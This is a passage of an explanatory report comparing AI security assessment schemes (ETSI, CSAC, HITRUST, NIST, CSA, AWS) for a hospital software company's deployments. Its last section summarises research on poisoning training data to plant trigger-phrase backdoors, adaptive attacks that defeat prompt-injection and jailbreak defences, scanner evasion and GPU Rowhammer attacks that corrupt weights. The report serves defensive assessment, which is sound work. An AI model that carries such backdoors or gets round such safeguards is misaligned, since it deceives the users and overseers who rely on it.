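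- **Side channels:** The tester takes at least 100,000 measurements of power use or electromagnetic radiation, looking for leaked keys.
- **Protected execution:** The tester tries to read or change protected memory through the operating system, the hypervisor or a physical probe.

Only the first two test mandatory requirements. The others test recommendations, which CSAC does not count when deciding whether a chip conforms. Secure boot is also only recommended for the chip. A buyer of a conforming accelerator would still have to ask whether it has a protected execution environment or checks its firmware at start-up.

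CSAC is more exact about updates than ETSI, which borrows its baseline on them from a standard for consumer devices. CSAC requires that a chip's firmware contain no high-severity flaw that a recognised vulnerability database published more than six months earlier. Six months is a long time to leave a serious flaw open, but a tester can check the rule with a scanner.

An assessor examining a hospital software company could carry out few of the hardware tests. Fault injection needs special equipment and precise timing signals from the manufacturer, and companies that rent out the hardware would not want customers to cut the power during a firmware update. It would be more practical for a laboratory to test each type of chip once. The assessor could then check that the data centre uses that chip with the firmware version that passed.

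CSAC has no test for isolation between tenants, even though ETSI makes it mandatory. An assessor could test for it by renting two shares of the same accelerator, writing a known pattern into the memory of the first and searching for it from the second. The assessor could also give up the first share and check whether its next user can find the pattern. If neither search finds it, that is evidence of isolation only for the driver version in use and the methods tried.

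### Deployment B in an ordinary cloud assessment

Suppose the firm that rents out the GPUs for deployment B has passed an ordinary cloud assessment. The table gives a rough judgement of how much of ETSI's specification that assessment would already cover, based on the general IT scope. Individual cloud schemes differ.

| Requirement | Status in ETSI's specification | Ordinary cloud assessment |
|---|---|---|
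| Encrypting stored and transmitted data | Shall | Checks |
| Separate keys for each tenant | Should | Often checks |
| Restricting access to logs | Shall | Checks |
| Logging events that concern models and datasets | Shall | Probably misses |
| Secure boot | Shall | May check the host, probably misses the accelerator |
| Isolating tenants on the accelerator | Shall | Checks virtual machines and networks, probably misses accelerator memory |
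| Enforcing that isolation in hardware | Should | Probably misses |
| Decryption tied to designated hardware | Should | Probably misses |
| Protecting the link between processor and accelerator | Should | Probably misses |
| Resuming interrupted training | Shall | Checks backups, probably misses whether training can resume |
| Checking the model's integrity before use | Should | Probably misses |
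| Model bill of materials | Should | Probably misses |

The company can close some of these gaps itself. It can record a hash of the tuned weights and check it each time the serving program starts. It can also keep a list of the datasets and the original model it used. Neither takes much work, and an assessor could verify both without visiting the data centre.

The company depends on the rental firm for secure boot, isolation and the link to the accelerator. The assessor should first find out whether other customers use the same accelerator at the same time. If the company rents whole machines, isolation within the accelerator matters less, and the main concerns are what previous customers left in the firmware and what the next customer could find in memory or on disk. If the company rents a share of a GPU, a certificate that covers only virtual machines and networks does not cover the isolation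 that ETSI expects within the GPU.

### Security levels, a US defence law and a Chinese standard

ETSI's requirements for a platform are much the same whoever might attack it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, instead bases its recommendations on how capable the attacker is. The report covers 38 distinct attack methods and five security levels, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes level 1 as enough to stop amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target.

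*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) develops the top level into a list of 43 controls, written as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan these years ahead. ETSI's specification has little on buildings or staff. The threats in the 2023 report include physical destruction and complete takeover by physical means or by deceiving people, but ETSI left measures against them out of scope.

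RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the techniques behind a model. It describes 44 attack methods and again has five levels. Protecting the accelerator would do little to keep these techniques secret, because a researcher can reveal them in a short conversation. The hospital company is more likely to face criminals who want patient records than a state's best hackers, so level 5 would be excessive for deployment B.

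In the US, security requirements for AI may become a condition of defence contracts. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework must cover cybersecurity and physical security. The department must then add it to its contract rules and to CMMC, its programme for assessing contractors that handle certain regulated data. The requirements would apply to companies that develop, store or host AI for the department.

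The department must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws. The department had not yet developed the framework when Crowell & Moring wrote in January 2026. Under the act, assessors will therefore have to examine AI systems, but how deeply they examine the accelerator depends on the framework the department writes.

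China has a national standard on the same subject as ETSI's. *GB/T 45958-2025* (2025), a recommended standard in force since February 2026, defines an AI computing platform as a system of software and hardware. Its layers are resources, scheduling and application support. Akin Gump's *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) reports that the May 2023 draft set out security modules and service interfaces, much as ETSI had done three months earlier. Huawei is the first-listed drafter of the national standard and also helped to draft CSAC's chip standard, so the two Chinese documents are not independent opinions about what accelerators need.

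The Chinese standard builds on general requirements for cloud services and personal data, and has a chapter on the responsibilities of the platform provider, the data provider, the model provider and the application provider. In deployment B, the rental firm would supply most of the platform. The hospital company would be the application provider, and probably also the model provider because it tuned the weights.

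## Fitting the requirements to a particular deployment

A company that trains its own model can check the training data for planted samples, but a company that calls another firm's model over an API cannot. Publishers of requirement sets deal with such differences through tailoring, which means choosing the requirements that apply to a particular system. The choice matters because an assessor tests only the requirements selected.

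### HITRUST's three questions

A company that combines HITRUST's AI assessment with a general one answers three questions in an online tool, which then produces the list of AI requirements:

1. Is the model rule-based, predictive or generative? The company ticks every type it uses.
2. Did confidential or regulated data go into the model's training, its tuning or the material that RAG adds to its prompts?
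3. Are the model's architecture and parameters confidential to the company?

The type of model determines the basic list of requirements. Every AI system has 27, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems and logging the model's inputs and outputs. A predictive model has nine more, mostly about data, for a total of 36. For a generative model, HITRUST counts the same nine and another five that apply only to generative AI, for a total of 41. One of the five limits which databases and functions the model can access.

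The other two questions concern leaks and theft. In HITRUST's summary, using sensitive data adds three requirements and having a confidential model adds two. The table shows the published totals. Its last column is a recount that starts from the published base for rule-based and predictive models and follows the note under each requirement on when it applies.

| Type of model | Sensitive data | Confidential model | Published total | Recount |
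|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | No | No | 27 | 27 |
| Rule-based | Yes | No | 27 | 29 |
| Rule-based | No | Yes | 27 | 30 |
| Rule-based | Yes | Yes | 27 | 30 |
| Predictive | No | No | 36 | 36 |
| Predictive | Yes | No | 38 | 39 |
| Predictive | No | Yes | 38 | 39 |
| Predictive | Yes | Yes | 40 | 40 |
| Generative | No | No | 41 | 39 |
| Generative | Yes | No | 44 | 42 |
| Generative | No | Yes | 43 | 42 |
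| Generative | Yes | Yes | 44 | 43 |

The published total for a generative system with sensitive data and a confidential model is 44 requirements. This is less than the sum of 41, three and two because some safeguards protect both the data and the model but are listed only once. For example, encrypting the stored files makes both harder to steal.

According to the notes, four requirements depend on the answers to the second and third questions. A company that used sensitive data must look for fields it can remove or anonymise. A company with a confidential model must limit the technical details it releases. In either case, the company must also encrypt stored files and make outputs less precise. Answering "yes" to one question therefore adds three requirements, and answering "yes" to both adds four. In the published totals, however, the additions overlap completely for generative models and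 not at all for predictive ones.

The notes also conflict with the basic total of 41 for generative models. That total includes all nine requirements that come with a predictive model, but HITRUST's note limits one of them to machine-learning models that are not generative. This requirement is to consider extra measures in training, such as using deliberately misleading examples. The notes also mark only four requirements as exclusively generative, while the summary has five. Removing one requirement from the predictive total of 36 and adding four gives 39.

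The most likely explanation is that HITRUST moved requirements between groups after it wrote the summaries. Its table of topics has a similar error, listing six requirements under software development when the specification has eight. The differences are small, but a company estimating the work should count the requirements in the list the online tool produces.

### The four deployments

The hospital software company would get these published totals:

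| Deployment | Type of model | Sensitive data | Confidential model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: model over an API | Generative | Yes, if sending notes counts as RAG | No | 44 |
| B: tuned model on rented GPUs | Generative | Yes | Tuned weights only | 44 |
| C: own predictive model | Predictive | Yes | Yes | 40 |
| D: fixed rules | Rule-based | No | Perhaps | 27 |

The total for A depends on what counts as RAG. The application fetches a patient's notes and adds them to the prompt, which fits HITRUST's description of the technique. But the company might argue that a button for summarising one record does not retrieve anything in the usual sense. It would then answer "no" to the second question and get 41 requirements, avoiding three. One of those three is to check whether the notes contain fields that could be left out, which would be useful for A because a patient's address is unlikely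 to help in summarising an illness.

In B, the third question is hard to answer because the architecture is public and the tuned weights are private. The published total is 44 whichever answer is chosen. C lacks only the four requirements that, according to the notes, apply only to generative models.

A and B get the same list of requirements because HITRUST does not ask who runs the software or the hardware. But in B the company also holds the weights, operates the serving software and rents the GPUs, so the same requirement can mean different work. For example, one requirement restricts who can change a deployed model. The supplier controls that access in A, while in B an assessor would examine the company's own accounts and permissions.

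The larger problem is that no answer to the three questions would add the safeguards that only a GPU operator needs, such as clearing GPU memory between customers. The general assessment therefore has to catch any weakness in the GPU hosts. HITRUST could give A and B different lists if it also asked who operates the serving software and the accelerators.

D has too many requirements for a system without a trained model. Version control, backups and approval of changes are sensible for a dose calculator, but any good IT assessment would include them. Other requirements fit badly, because the company would have to train its developers in AI security every year and test the calculator against AI-specific threats before deploying a new version of its rules.

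HITRUST considers five of its 13 threats, including theft and tampering, relevant to rule-based systems. In D, theft would mean somebody copying the program, and tampering would mean somebody altering the table of doses. An ordinary assessor should already consider both.

In the same list of threats, HITRUST applies model theft to predictive and rule-based systems but not to generative ones. The list therefore omits the theft of B's tuned weights, which may reveal patient notes, though it includes the theft of D's dosing rules. The requirements do cover B, because they restrict access to generative models too. But if the company copied the list into its own register of threats, it would leave out one of the most serious threats to B.

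### Several products in one assessment

A company can put several products into one assessment. HITRUST then applies a "high-water mark" to the second and third questions, which means the company answers "yes" if that is correct for any of its models. For example, a company with one open-source model and one confidential model has to answer as if it had only the confidential one.

If the hospital software company put A and D into one assessment, the list would have 44 requirements, 17 more than D would get alone. Some of the 17 could not apply to D, such as the one on changes to the tools that a language model uses. Taken literally, the requirement to make outputs less precise would be dangerous, because a dose calculator has to give an exact dose. HITRUST's example is rounding or omitting a confidence score, which D does not produce, so a sensible assessor would accept that nothing needs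 to change.

The rule would mainly create extra paperwork for the company, which would have to explain why each unsuitable requirement did not apply to D. A careless assessor could also insist on pointless changes. The burden is smaller when the products are similar. For A and C together, the list would still have 44 requirements, but the one on extra measures in training would at least fit C.

The company can avoid the problem with D by leaving it out of the AI assessment. The online tool lists the systems in the general assessment, and HITRUST lets the company tick only the ones it wants to include. Leaving D out would be the best choice, because its risks are those of ordinary software and the general assessment would still cover it.

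However, the company could tick A and leave out B. Its certificate would be accurate, but a hospital that bought B could easily misread it. HITRUST issues a version of the certification letter that details the scope, and a buyer should ask for that version.

### Reusing a supplier's results

Inheritance, the reuse of a supplier's assessed result, is useful for AI because a supplier may have done much of the work before the customer's application existed. The hospital software company cannot go back and check the data on which another firm trained its model. HITRUST sorts the requirements by who has to do the work:

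| Who does the work | Can the company inherit the result? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company that provides the application | No | Letting staff check the model's output before relying on it |
| The company and its supplier, separately | No | Assigning responsibility for AI security |
| The company and its supplier, together | No | Putting security requirements in their contract |
| Each for its own part of the system | Partly | Logging inputs and outputs |
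| The supplier | Fully | Restricting access to the model |

HITRUST's summary lists 21 of the 44 requirements as partly inheritable and four as fully inheritable, together 57%. The notes under the requirements list 12 as partly inheritable and 13 as fully inheritable. The total is 25 either way, but the split affects how much work is left for a company. It still has to show an assessor its own share of a partly inheritable requirement, whereas a fully inheritable one may need no further evidence from it.

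At least one of the notes looks wrong. HITRUST marks the encryption of traffic to and from the model as fully inheritable, on the grounds that it may be the sole responsibility of the application provider. But the application provider is the company that would inherit the result. A company should check HITRUST's separate matrix of shared responsibilities before assuming that a supplier's result will count.

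The supplier must also take part in HITRUST's inheritance programme and share the results of an assessment that includes the AI requirements. A supplier with only a general HITRUST certificate would not qualify. Neither would a supplier with good security but a different certificate, though its documents might still be useful evidence.

General IT requirements are easier to inherit. HITRUST says a health company that uses a certified cloud provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, can inherit up to 85% of them. A cloud provider can lock the doors of a data centre for all its customers, but it cannot decide which patient records a customer's application should send to a model.

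A and B have the same total but would inherit very different amounts. In A, the supplier stores the model, restricts access to it and holds the records of its training. If the supplier meets both conditions, the company could reuse the supplier's results for all of these.

In B, the company does most of that work itself. The original developer probably has no contract with the company. The firm that rents out the GPUs can pass on results about its buildings and machines, but the company must show how it protects the tuned weights and the tuning data.

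HITRUST wrote in the specification that the largest cloud and AI providers already had r2 certificates covering their AI computing infrastructure, so the company should ask the rental firm whether its certificate includes the GPU service. In C, the company trained the model and runs the machines, so it would have very little to inherit.

### When a supplier has nothing to share

If the model supplier in A does not take part in the inheritance programme, the company might want a carve-out, which excludes a supplier's part of the system from the assessment. HITRUST allows carve-outs when the company combines the AI assessment with an e1 or i1, but prohibits them with an r2. This rule comes from the general assessment, and HITRUST also applies it to AI suppliers.

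With an e1 or i1, the company could get a certificate that leaves the model supplier out. It would still have a good deal to show about its own work:

- It evaluated the supplier's security before signing up and has repeated the evaluation since.
- Its contract sets out its AI security requirements.
- It read the model card, the developer's description of the model and its limits, before deployment, and it reads the release notes before moving to a new version.
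- It checks prompts for suspicious content and filters sensitive data out of answers.
- It logs each request with the version of the model that answered it.
- Doctors can check a summary before they rely on it.

A hospital could not learn from any of this whether the supplier's staff can read patient notes or whether the supplier has patched its servers. A supplier evaluation may be thorough, or it may be a questionnaire that the supplier filled in about itself, so the hospital should ask to see the evaluation.

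For an r2, the company would have to account for the supplier's part. It could ask for the supplier's audit reports, or for enough access for the assessor to test the controls. A small software company has little power to demand either from a large AI provider, so it may have to change suppliers or settle for an e1 or i1. HITRUST allows some deficiencies, so the company might still be certified if it lacked evidence for a few requirements.

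The prohibition on exclusions makes an r2-based certificate more informative about suppliers, but also harder to get for companies that buy their models. An e1-based or i1-based certificate might exclude most of the AI system. HITRUST wrote these rules for combined assessments, but the standalone certificate has no general assessment to supply a rule, so a buyer should ask how it covers suppliers.

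### NIST's use cases

NIST starts with how an organisation uses AI. In August 2025 it announced five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. By NIST's definition, an agent can make decisions and act with limited human supervision.

Pillitteri and Vassilev, presenting for NIST, set out four steps in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (2025). An organisation picks its use case, assesses the risks, chooses and adapts controls for those risks, and looks for gaps in the controls it already has.

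In Pillitteri and Vassilev's example, the risk is that somebody corrupts a model to plant a backdoor or make it perform worse. They suggest 11 controls, including least privilege, integrity checks and supply-chain controls. The organisation then checks whether its existing controls cover the model. It may already run integrity checks on its servers but not on the files that hold the weights.

NIST also adapts the controls themselves. Many controls in its catalogue have a blank for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. In the outline for predictive AI, NIST suggests scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. This suits AI better than quarterly scans, because a company might replace its model several times within a quarter.

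Unlike HITRUST, NIST considers where the model runs. For generative AI, Pillitteri and Vassilev distinguish a model on the organisation's premises from one hosted by a third party. A is hosted by a third party. B is harder to place because the company operates the model on another firm's machines. The company needs both the advice on protecting weights that an organisation with its own servers would follow and the advice on checking a supplier.

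The overlays assume the baseline for systems where a security failure would do moderate harm. NIST has asked for alternatives to this assumption. That baseline could be too low for some hospital systems, where an altered result might kill someone.

NIST describes the overlays as suggestions, and an organisation can use as many or as few as it finds relevant. Two hospitals with the same software could therefore start from the same overlay and end up with different controls.

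### Roles and degrees of ownership

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix assigns responsibility by role to cloud service providers, model providers, orchestrated service providers (roughly, firms whose services connect models to data and other software), application providers and customers. The hospital software company is an application provider in A, and in C it is also the model provider.

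In B, the rental firm is the cloud service provider. The company is the application provider, and its tuning makes it at least partly a model provider, a role it shares with the original developer. An auditor who follows the guidelines for model providers would want evidence about training, but the company can provide it only for the tuning. The rest would have to come from the original developer, which may never respond to the auditor.

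Roles are nevertheless a good way to divide work between suppliers. They separate the rental firm from the company that runs the model, which HITRUST's three questions do not. They also make it harder for each firm to assume the other is responsible for a driver update. The division works only if the contract follows it, because an audit guideline does not bind the rental firm.

Amazon Web Services' scoping matrix for generative AI has five scopes, which rise with the customer's control over the model:

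1. a consumer application
2. a business application with AI features
3. an application that the customer builds on an existing model
4. a model that the customer has tuned
5. a model that the customer has trained

A is in scope 3 and B is in scope 4. A nurse who pastes notes into a public chatbot is in scope 1, so the matrix covers a risk that HITRUST leaves out of its AI certificate. C would resemble scope 5, but the matrix is for generative AI and C's model is predictive. D does not fit any of the scopes.

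The scopes are easy to understand and could help the company plan a project. But they don't depend on who owns the hardware, so a tuned model is in scope 4 whether it runs on the company's own GPUs, on a rented machine or in a service that the cloud provider manages. The provider would maintain the drivers in the managed service, while the company might have to update them on a rented machine.

### An agent that uses a tuned model

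If the company extends B so that the tuned model can order blood tests as well as summarise notes, the product becomes an agent with a tuned generative model. It then fits more than one category in some of these schemes.

HITRUST's published total stays at 44. The list already had requirements on giving the model as few privileges as possible, controlling changes to its tools and letting staff stop its actions, but an assessor would now have more to test under them. Agents and language models use the same list, so nobody has to argue about which the product mainly is. The drawback is that a buyer could not tell from the total that the product can order tests.

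Under NIST's approach, the company would need the overlays for generative AI and single agents. It might also need the one for developers, because it tuned the model. NIST intends organisations with several types of AI to use the overlays together, with separate sets of controls for the risks of each type. The same control could then appear in more than one overlay with different guidance. For example, least privilege might apply to the tuning data in one overlay and to the hospital's ordering system in another, and the company would need to follow both.

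Two overlays could also fill in the same blank with different values, such as different intervals between scans. The outline has no rule for such conflicts. A company would presumably choose the stricter value, much as it does under HITRUST's high-water mark.

Overlaps of this kind will be common. ExecutiveGov reports that the concept paper's example of an agent is an office assistant that creates calendar entries. Such an assistant would usually run on a generative model, so it too fits at least two use cases. CDO Magazine's *NIST Developing AI Security Control Overlays to Address Emerging Risks* (2025) reports that the concept paper describes each use case as a "category of common basic scenarios". The use cases therefore make more sense as starting points than as mutually exclusive product categories.

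In the AI Controls Matrix, the company keeps its roles as application provider and model provider. If it also operates the software that connects the model to the ordering system, it might count as an orchestrated service provider too, and would then hold all three roles.

The product stays in scope 4 of the AWS matrix, because the ability to order tests does not change who owns the model. But it greatly increases the damage a planted instruction could do, so the company would have to consider that ability separately.

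| Scheme | What decides the category | Result for the agent | Does the operator of the GPUs affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | Type of model, data and confidentiality | Generative, 44 requirements | No |
| NIST | Type of AI and how the organisation uses it | Two overlays, perhaps three | Partly, through guidance on who hosts the model |
| AI Controls Matrix | Role in the supply chain | Two roles, perhaps three | Yes, the cloud provider has its own role |
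| AWS's scoping matrix | Ownership of the model and its data | Scope 4 | No |

NIST has invited the public to comment on problems of this kind by email, at workshops and in a Slack channel. Its project page does not summarise the responses, so readers cannot tell from it whether anyone has objected to overlapping use cases.

NIST has reduced the number of divisions, though. The concept paper split predictive AI into four cases, according to where the model ran and what data it used. The outline has two cases, predicting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants, and each covers both models on the organisation's premises and models hosted by a third party. NIST also plans to cover single and multiple agents in one volume.

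NIST does not attribute either change to public comments. It credits feedback for only one decision, which was to develop one use case at a time. It had planned to publish the full draft for predictive AI by June 2026, but the draft is still not on the project page.

### A fixed list or a tailored one

With a fixed list, every applicant would face the same requirements, so a hospital could compare two vendors without knowing how either had described its product. But the comparison would be less exact than it looked. D and B might both pass all 44 requirements, D because many of them did not apply and B because the company had done the work to meet them.

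A freely tailored list can fit much better. Under NIST's approach, the company could add controls for GPU memory to B and leave them out of A. But it would add them only if its risk assessment identified the danger, which a company that knew little about accelerators might miss. A hospital would also have to read the risk assessment to learn why a control was missing.

HITRUST's method is a compromise. For an assessment with a single type of model, the published totals allow at most nine different lists of requirements, so two vendors who give the same answers get the same list. Most answers are also easy to check. An assessor can find out whether a model is generative and whether the tuning data contains patient notes. In the recount, wrong answers to the second and third questions remove at most four requirements.

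A vendor could gain more by leaving a product or a supplier out of the assessment. The most serious weakness is that even an honest applicant cannot get a list of requirements that reflects who operates the GPUs.

A short questionnaire still seems the best choice for certificates that buyers want to compare, if it covers the facts that change the risks. HITRUST could add the question about who operates the serving software and accelerators, and print all the answers on the certificate. B would then have to meet additional requirements, for example on driver updates and isolation from other customers, while A would have to obtain evidence about these matters from the supplier. B's assessment would cost more, and a small company might reasonably want proof that the extra requirements stop real attacks before paying for them.

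## Laboratory attacks on models and accelerators

Laboratory experiments can prove that a model or accelerator can fail while ordinary IT controls hold, but they can't show how often this happens, because researchers choose a target they expect to be weak and may spend months on it.

### Poisoned training data

Much of the text language models learn from comes from the public web, where anyone can add to it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise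 behave normally.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would protect large models because even a small percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of text. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

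The same pattern appeared in tuning, which the hospital software company does itself in deployment B. The researchers tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on examples of refusing harmful requests, and added poisoned examples of complying when the trigger was present. Whether the backdoor worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The company therefore could not rely on a large number of genuine notes to dilute a few planted ones.

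An attacker might be able to poison a model's original training data without breaking into anything, by publishing documents where the developer's software collects text. To poison the tuning data, an attacker would have to get examples into a smaller, private collection, perhaps by working for a contractor that supplies it. Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how practical this second attack is.

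HITRUST's requirement to check training data for planted samples addresses this weakness, and a general IT assessment has no equivalent. An assessor using only the general list would ask who can change the dataset, which helps against an intruder but not against planted text collected in the normal way. A check for planted samples would probably have found documents full of gibberish, but it might miss fluent text that trains the model to behave badly.

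These laboratory results may not apply to models on sale. Developers train a model further before they release it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic further training. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also tested only simple behaviours, and teaching a model to leave allergies out of one hospital's summaries might take more examples.

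### Prompt injection by attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. For most of these defences, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded in their own tests. Nasr and colleagues got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

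The results differ because developers had mostly tested their defences with fixed lists of known attacks, or with automated methods that used little computing power, whereas the attackers in the new experiments used the result of each attempt to improve the next. Some of these attackers were programs, and others were among the more than 500 people who entered an online competition.

One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any outside text to keep the model on its task. Another, Spotlighting, uses special markers to indicate which text the model should trust. On a set of test tasks for AI agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but a program that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in the competition found 178 successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching and 265 on Spotlighting.

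The researchers wanted to know whether anyone could beat a defence at all, so they gave attackers plenty of computing power and, in some settings, full knowledge of the model. Their success rates are therefore not estimates of the risk to a hospital. Somebody who plants a sentence in a referral letter would normally never see the summary, so they could not learn from a failure. They could practise on the same supplier's model through their own account, but would have to guess the company's system prompt and filters.

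HITRUST requires the company to check prompts for suspicious content and to test against AI-specific threats before deployment. A company could meet both requirements with a filter tested only against a fixed list of attacks, so an assessor should ask whether the testers were free to adapt their attacks. Penetration testers do adapt, but in an ordinary IT assessment they look for ways into servers and accounts, and would try planted instructions only if the scope mentioned them.

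Since a determined attacker can get past most filters, limits on the model's permissions matter more. A planted sentence may still corrupt a summary, but it can't make the model order a blood test if the application gives the model no way to do so. Least privilege is a standard IT requirement, but assessors who know only ordinary IT could easily forget to apply it to the model.

### Downloaded weights and the limits of checksums

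The company in deployment B starts from a model that somebody else trained. It can check the download with a checksum, or hash, a short code computed from every byte of a file. If anybody changes the file, the code changes too, so the company computes the code for its own copy and compares it with the one the developer published.

A matching checksum proves that the company has the same file the developer released, but it does not show how the model will behave. If the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned documents, or a dishonest employee altered the weights before release, the published checksum was computed from the backdoored file, and the company's copy will match it. A digital signature adds evidence of who released the file but does not reveal a backdoor either. Checksums for ordinary software have the same limit, but a reviewer can read a program's source code, whereas nobody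 can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights.

Testing a model's answers is a poor way to find a backdoor. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) points out that tests on ordinary inputs miss behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Such behaviour can also survive safety training. Even testing with a close guess at the trigger may not reveal it. The poisoned models that Souly and colleagues tuned usually behaved normally when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

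Some researchers now look for backdoors in a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses patterns in a fine-tuned model's weights to rank the tokens in its vocabulary, without running the model. A high rank suggests that a token belongs to a trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token came from the trigger phrase. Khilar fixed the rule before creating the test backdoors, which makes the result more convincing.

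However, both models Khilar tested were small by current standards, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it. In eight models trained to evade the scan, some parts of the weights still pointed to the trigger, but the trigger no longer ranked first overall.

Other scanners have limits too. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers backdoors that an attacker adds to a finished model by changing a small number of weights. Its scanner compares weights, searches for triggers and inspects the model's output. The paper recommends it for deciding which models need a closer look, and warns against using it to declare a model clean. An earlier scanner, TRACE, scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and needed examples of backdoored models for comparison.

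To exploit this weakness, an attacker only has to publish a model that other people download. HITRUST requires the company to check signatures or hashes on downloaded models, and a general IT assessment may include the same check for software. A backdoored model that came straight from its publisher would pass either check. A stricter requirement would not help much yet, because nobody has a reliable test for backdoors. An assessor can still check where the model came from and how much damage it could do if it misbehaved.

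### Memory errors on a GPU

Computer memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. If a program reads one row of cells rapidly enough, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers call this Rowhammer, and have used it against the memory of ordinary processors for more than a decade. It lets a program change data it has no permission to access.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such errors on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They could flip only eight bits in the parts of the memory they examined, but this was enough to ruin five image-recognition models. The most damaging errors flipped the bit that most affects a weight's size, making the weight tens of thousands of times larger. One model's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.02% after a single error. The location of the error mattered a great deal, since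 two of the four bits they used in the attack had almost no effect.

The attacker in this experiment had ordinary user privileges on a GPU that users shared by taking turns. The attacker did not use a stolen password or rely on a missing security update. The attack did require a common memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, and the card's error correction had to be off.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a second attack from the same University of Toronto group, went much further by using memory errors to change the tables that control which parts of GPU memory a program can use. The attacking program could then read and alter everything in the GPU's memory. The researchers extracted secret encryption keys and the weights of a language model. They also altered NVIDIA's code in GPU memory, which reduced image models' accuracy to zero without changing the weights, so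 a check of the model's files would have found nothing wrong.

They then used weaknesses in NVIDIA's driver to take over the host computer, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. An attack that begins on the accelerator can therefore end with control of the host, which an ordinary IT assessment tries to prevent.

### Error correction and its cost

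NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by advising customers to turn on error correction, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. Error correction stores extra bits alongside the data. On the A6000, it can repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. In the GPUHammer experiments, Lin and colleagues found that error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It also takes up about 6.5% of the memory.

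The hospital software company could probably accept that drawback, but a firm that rents out thousands of cards might not. While working on GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default. Operators of newer cards may not have to make this choice. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction built into the memory chips turn it on automatically.

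Error correction would have stopped both GPUHammer and GPUBreach, but it did not stop *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). *GPUThor* produced between 72,000 and 377,000 errors per gigabyte on four types of card, compared with about 16 in GPUHammer. With so many errors, two or three sometimes fell in the same block. The researchers could still crash an A6000 about once an hour with error correction turned on.

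They could also take over the host, with about four days of preparation and an attack that took less than two minutes. One version worked only with the IOMMU off, while the other worked with it on but depended on a rare triple error that the card miscorrected without raising an alarm. The group found one such error in its tests with error correction on.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works on all four types of card with error correction on. The paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The other three cards were rented from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn error correction on. For those cards, the provider's setting would matter more to an assessor than the customer's security policy.

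The attacks have not worked on every GPU. Lin and colleagues could not produce errors with GPUThor on the newer cards they tried, or on cards with HBM, the high-bandwidth memory in server accelerators such as NVIDIA's A100. This is encouraging for large data centres, but the sample is small. According to the GPUHammer website, GPU memory is soldered in place, so researchers cannot test many chips by swapping them in and out of one machine.

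NVIDIA published new advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a network that shares computers for scientific research, summarised it for its members. NVIDIA recommends using error correction together with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing how users share GPUs. It also recommends data-centre products for customers who need more assurance. A driver update does not fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware.

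An ordinary IT assessment would probably miss this weakness. According to OSG, GPUThor has no CVE number, the identifier for a known flaw in public catalogues. Scanners that look for missing updates generally rely on these catalogues, so they could find no problem with a vulnerable card. CSAC's rule against firmware with old, serious flaws would not catch it either, since the rule depends on a vulnerability database.

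HITRUST has no requirement that mentions accelerator memory. One customer can use GPUHammer to attack another only if both customers' data is in the same section of memory, so ETSI's recommendation to give customers separate memory would probably have prevented this attack. ETSI's mandatory rule on isolation, however, might still allow customers to take turns on the same card.

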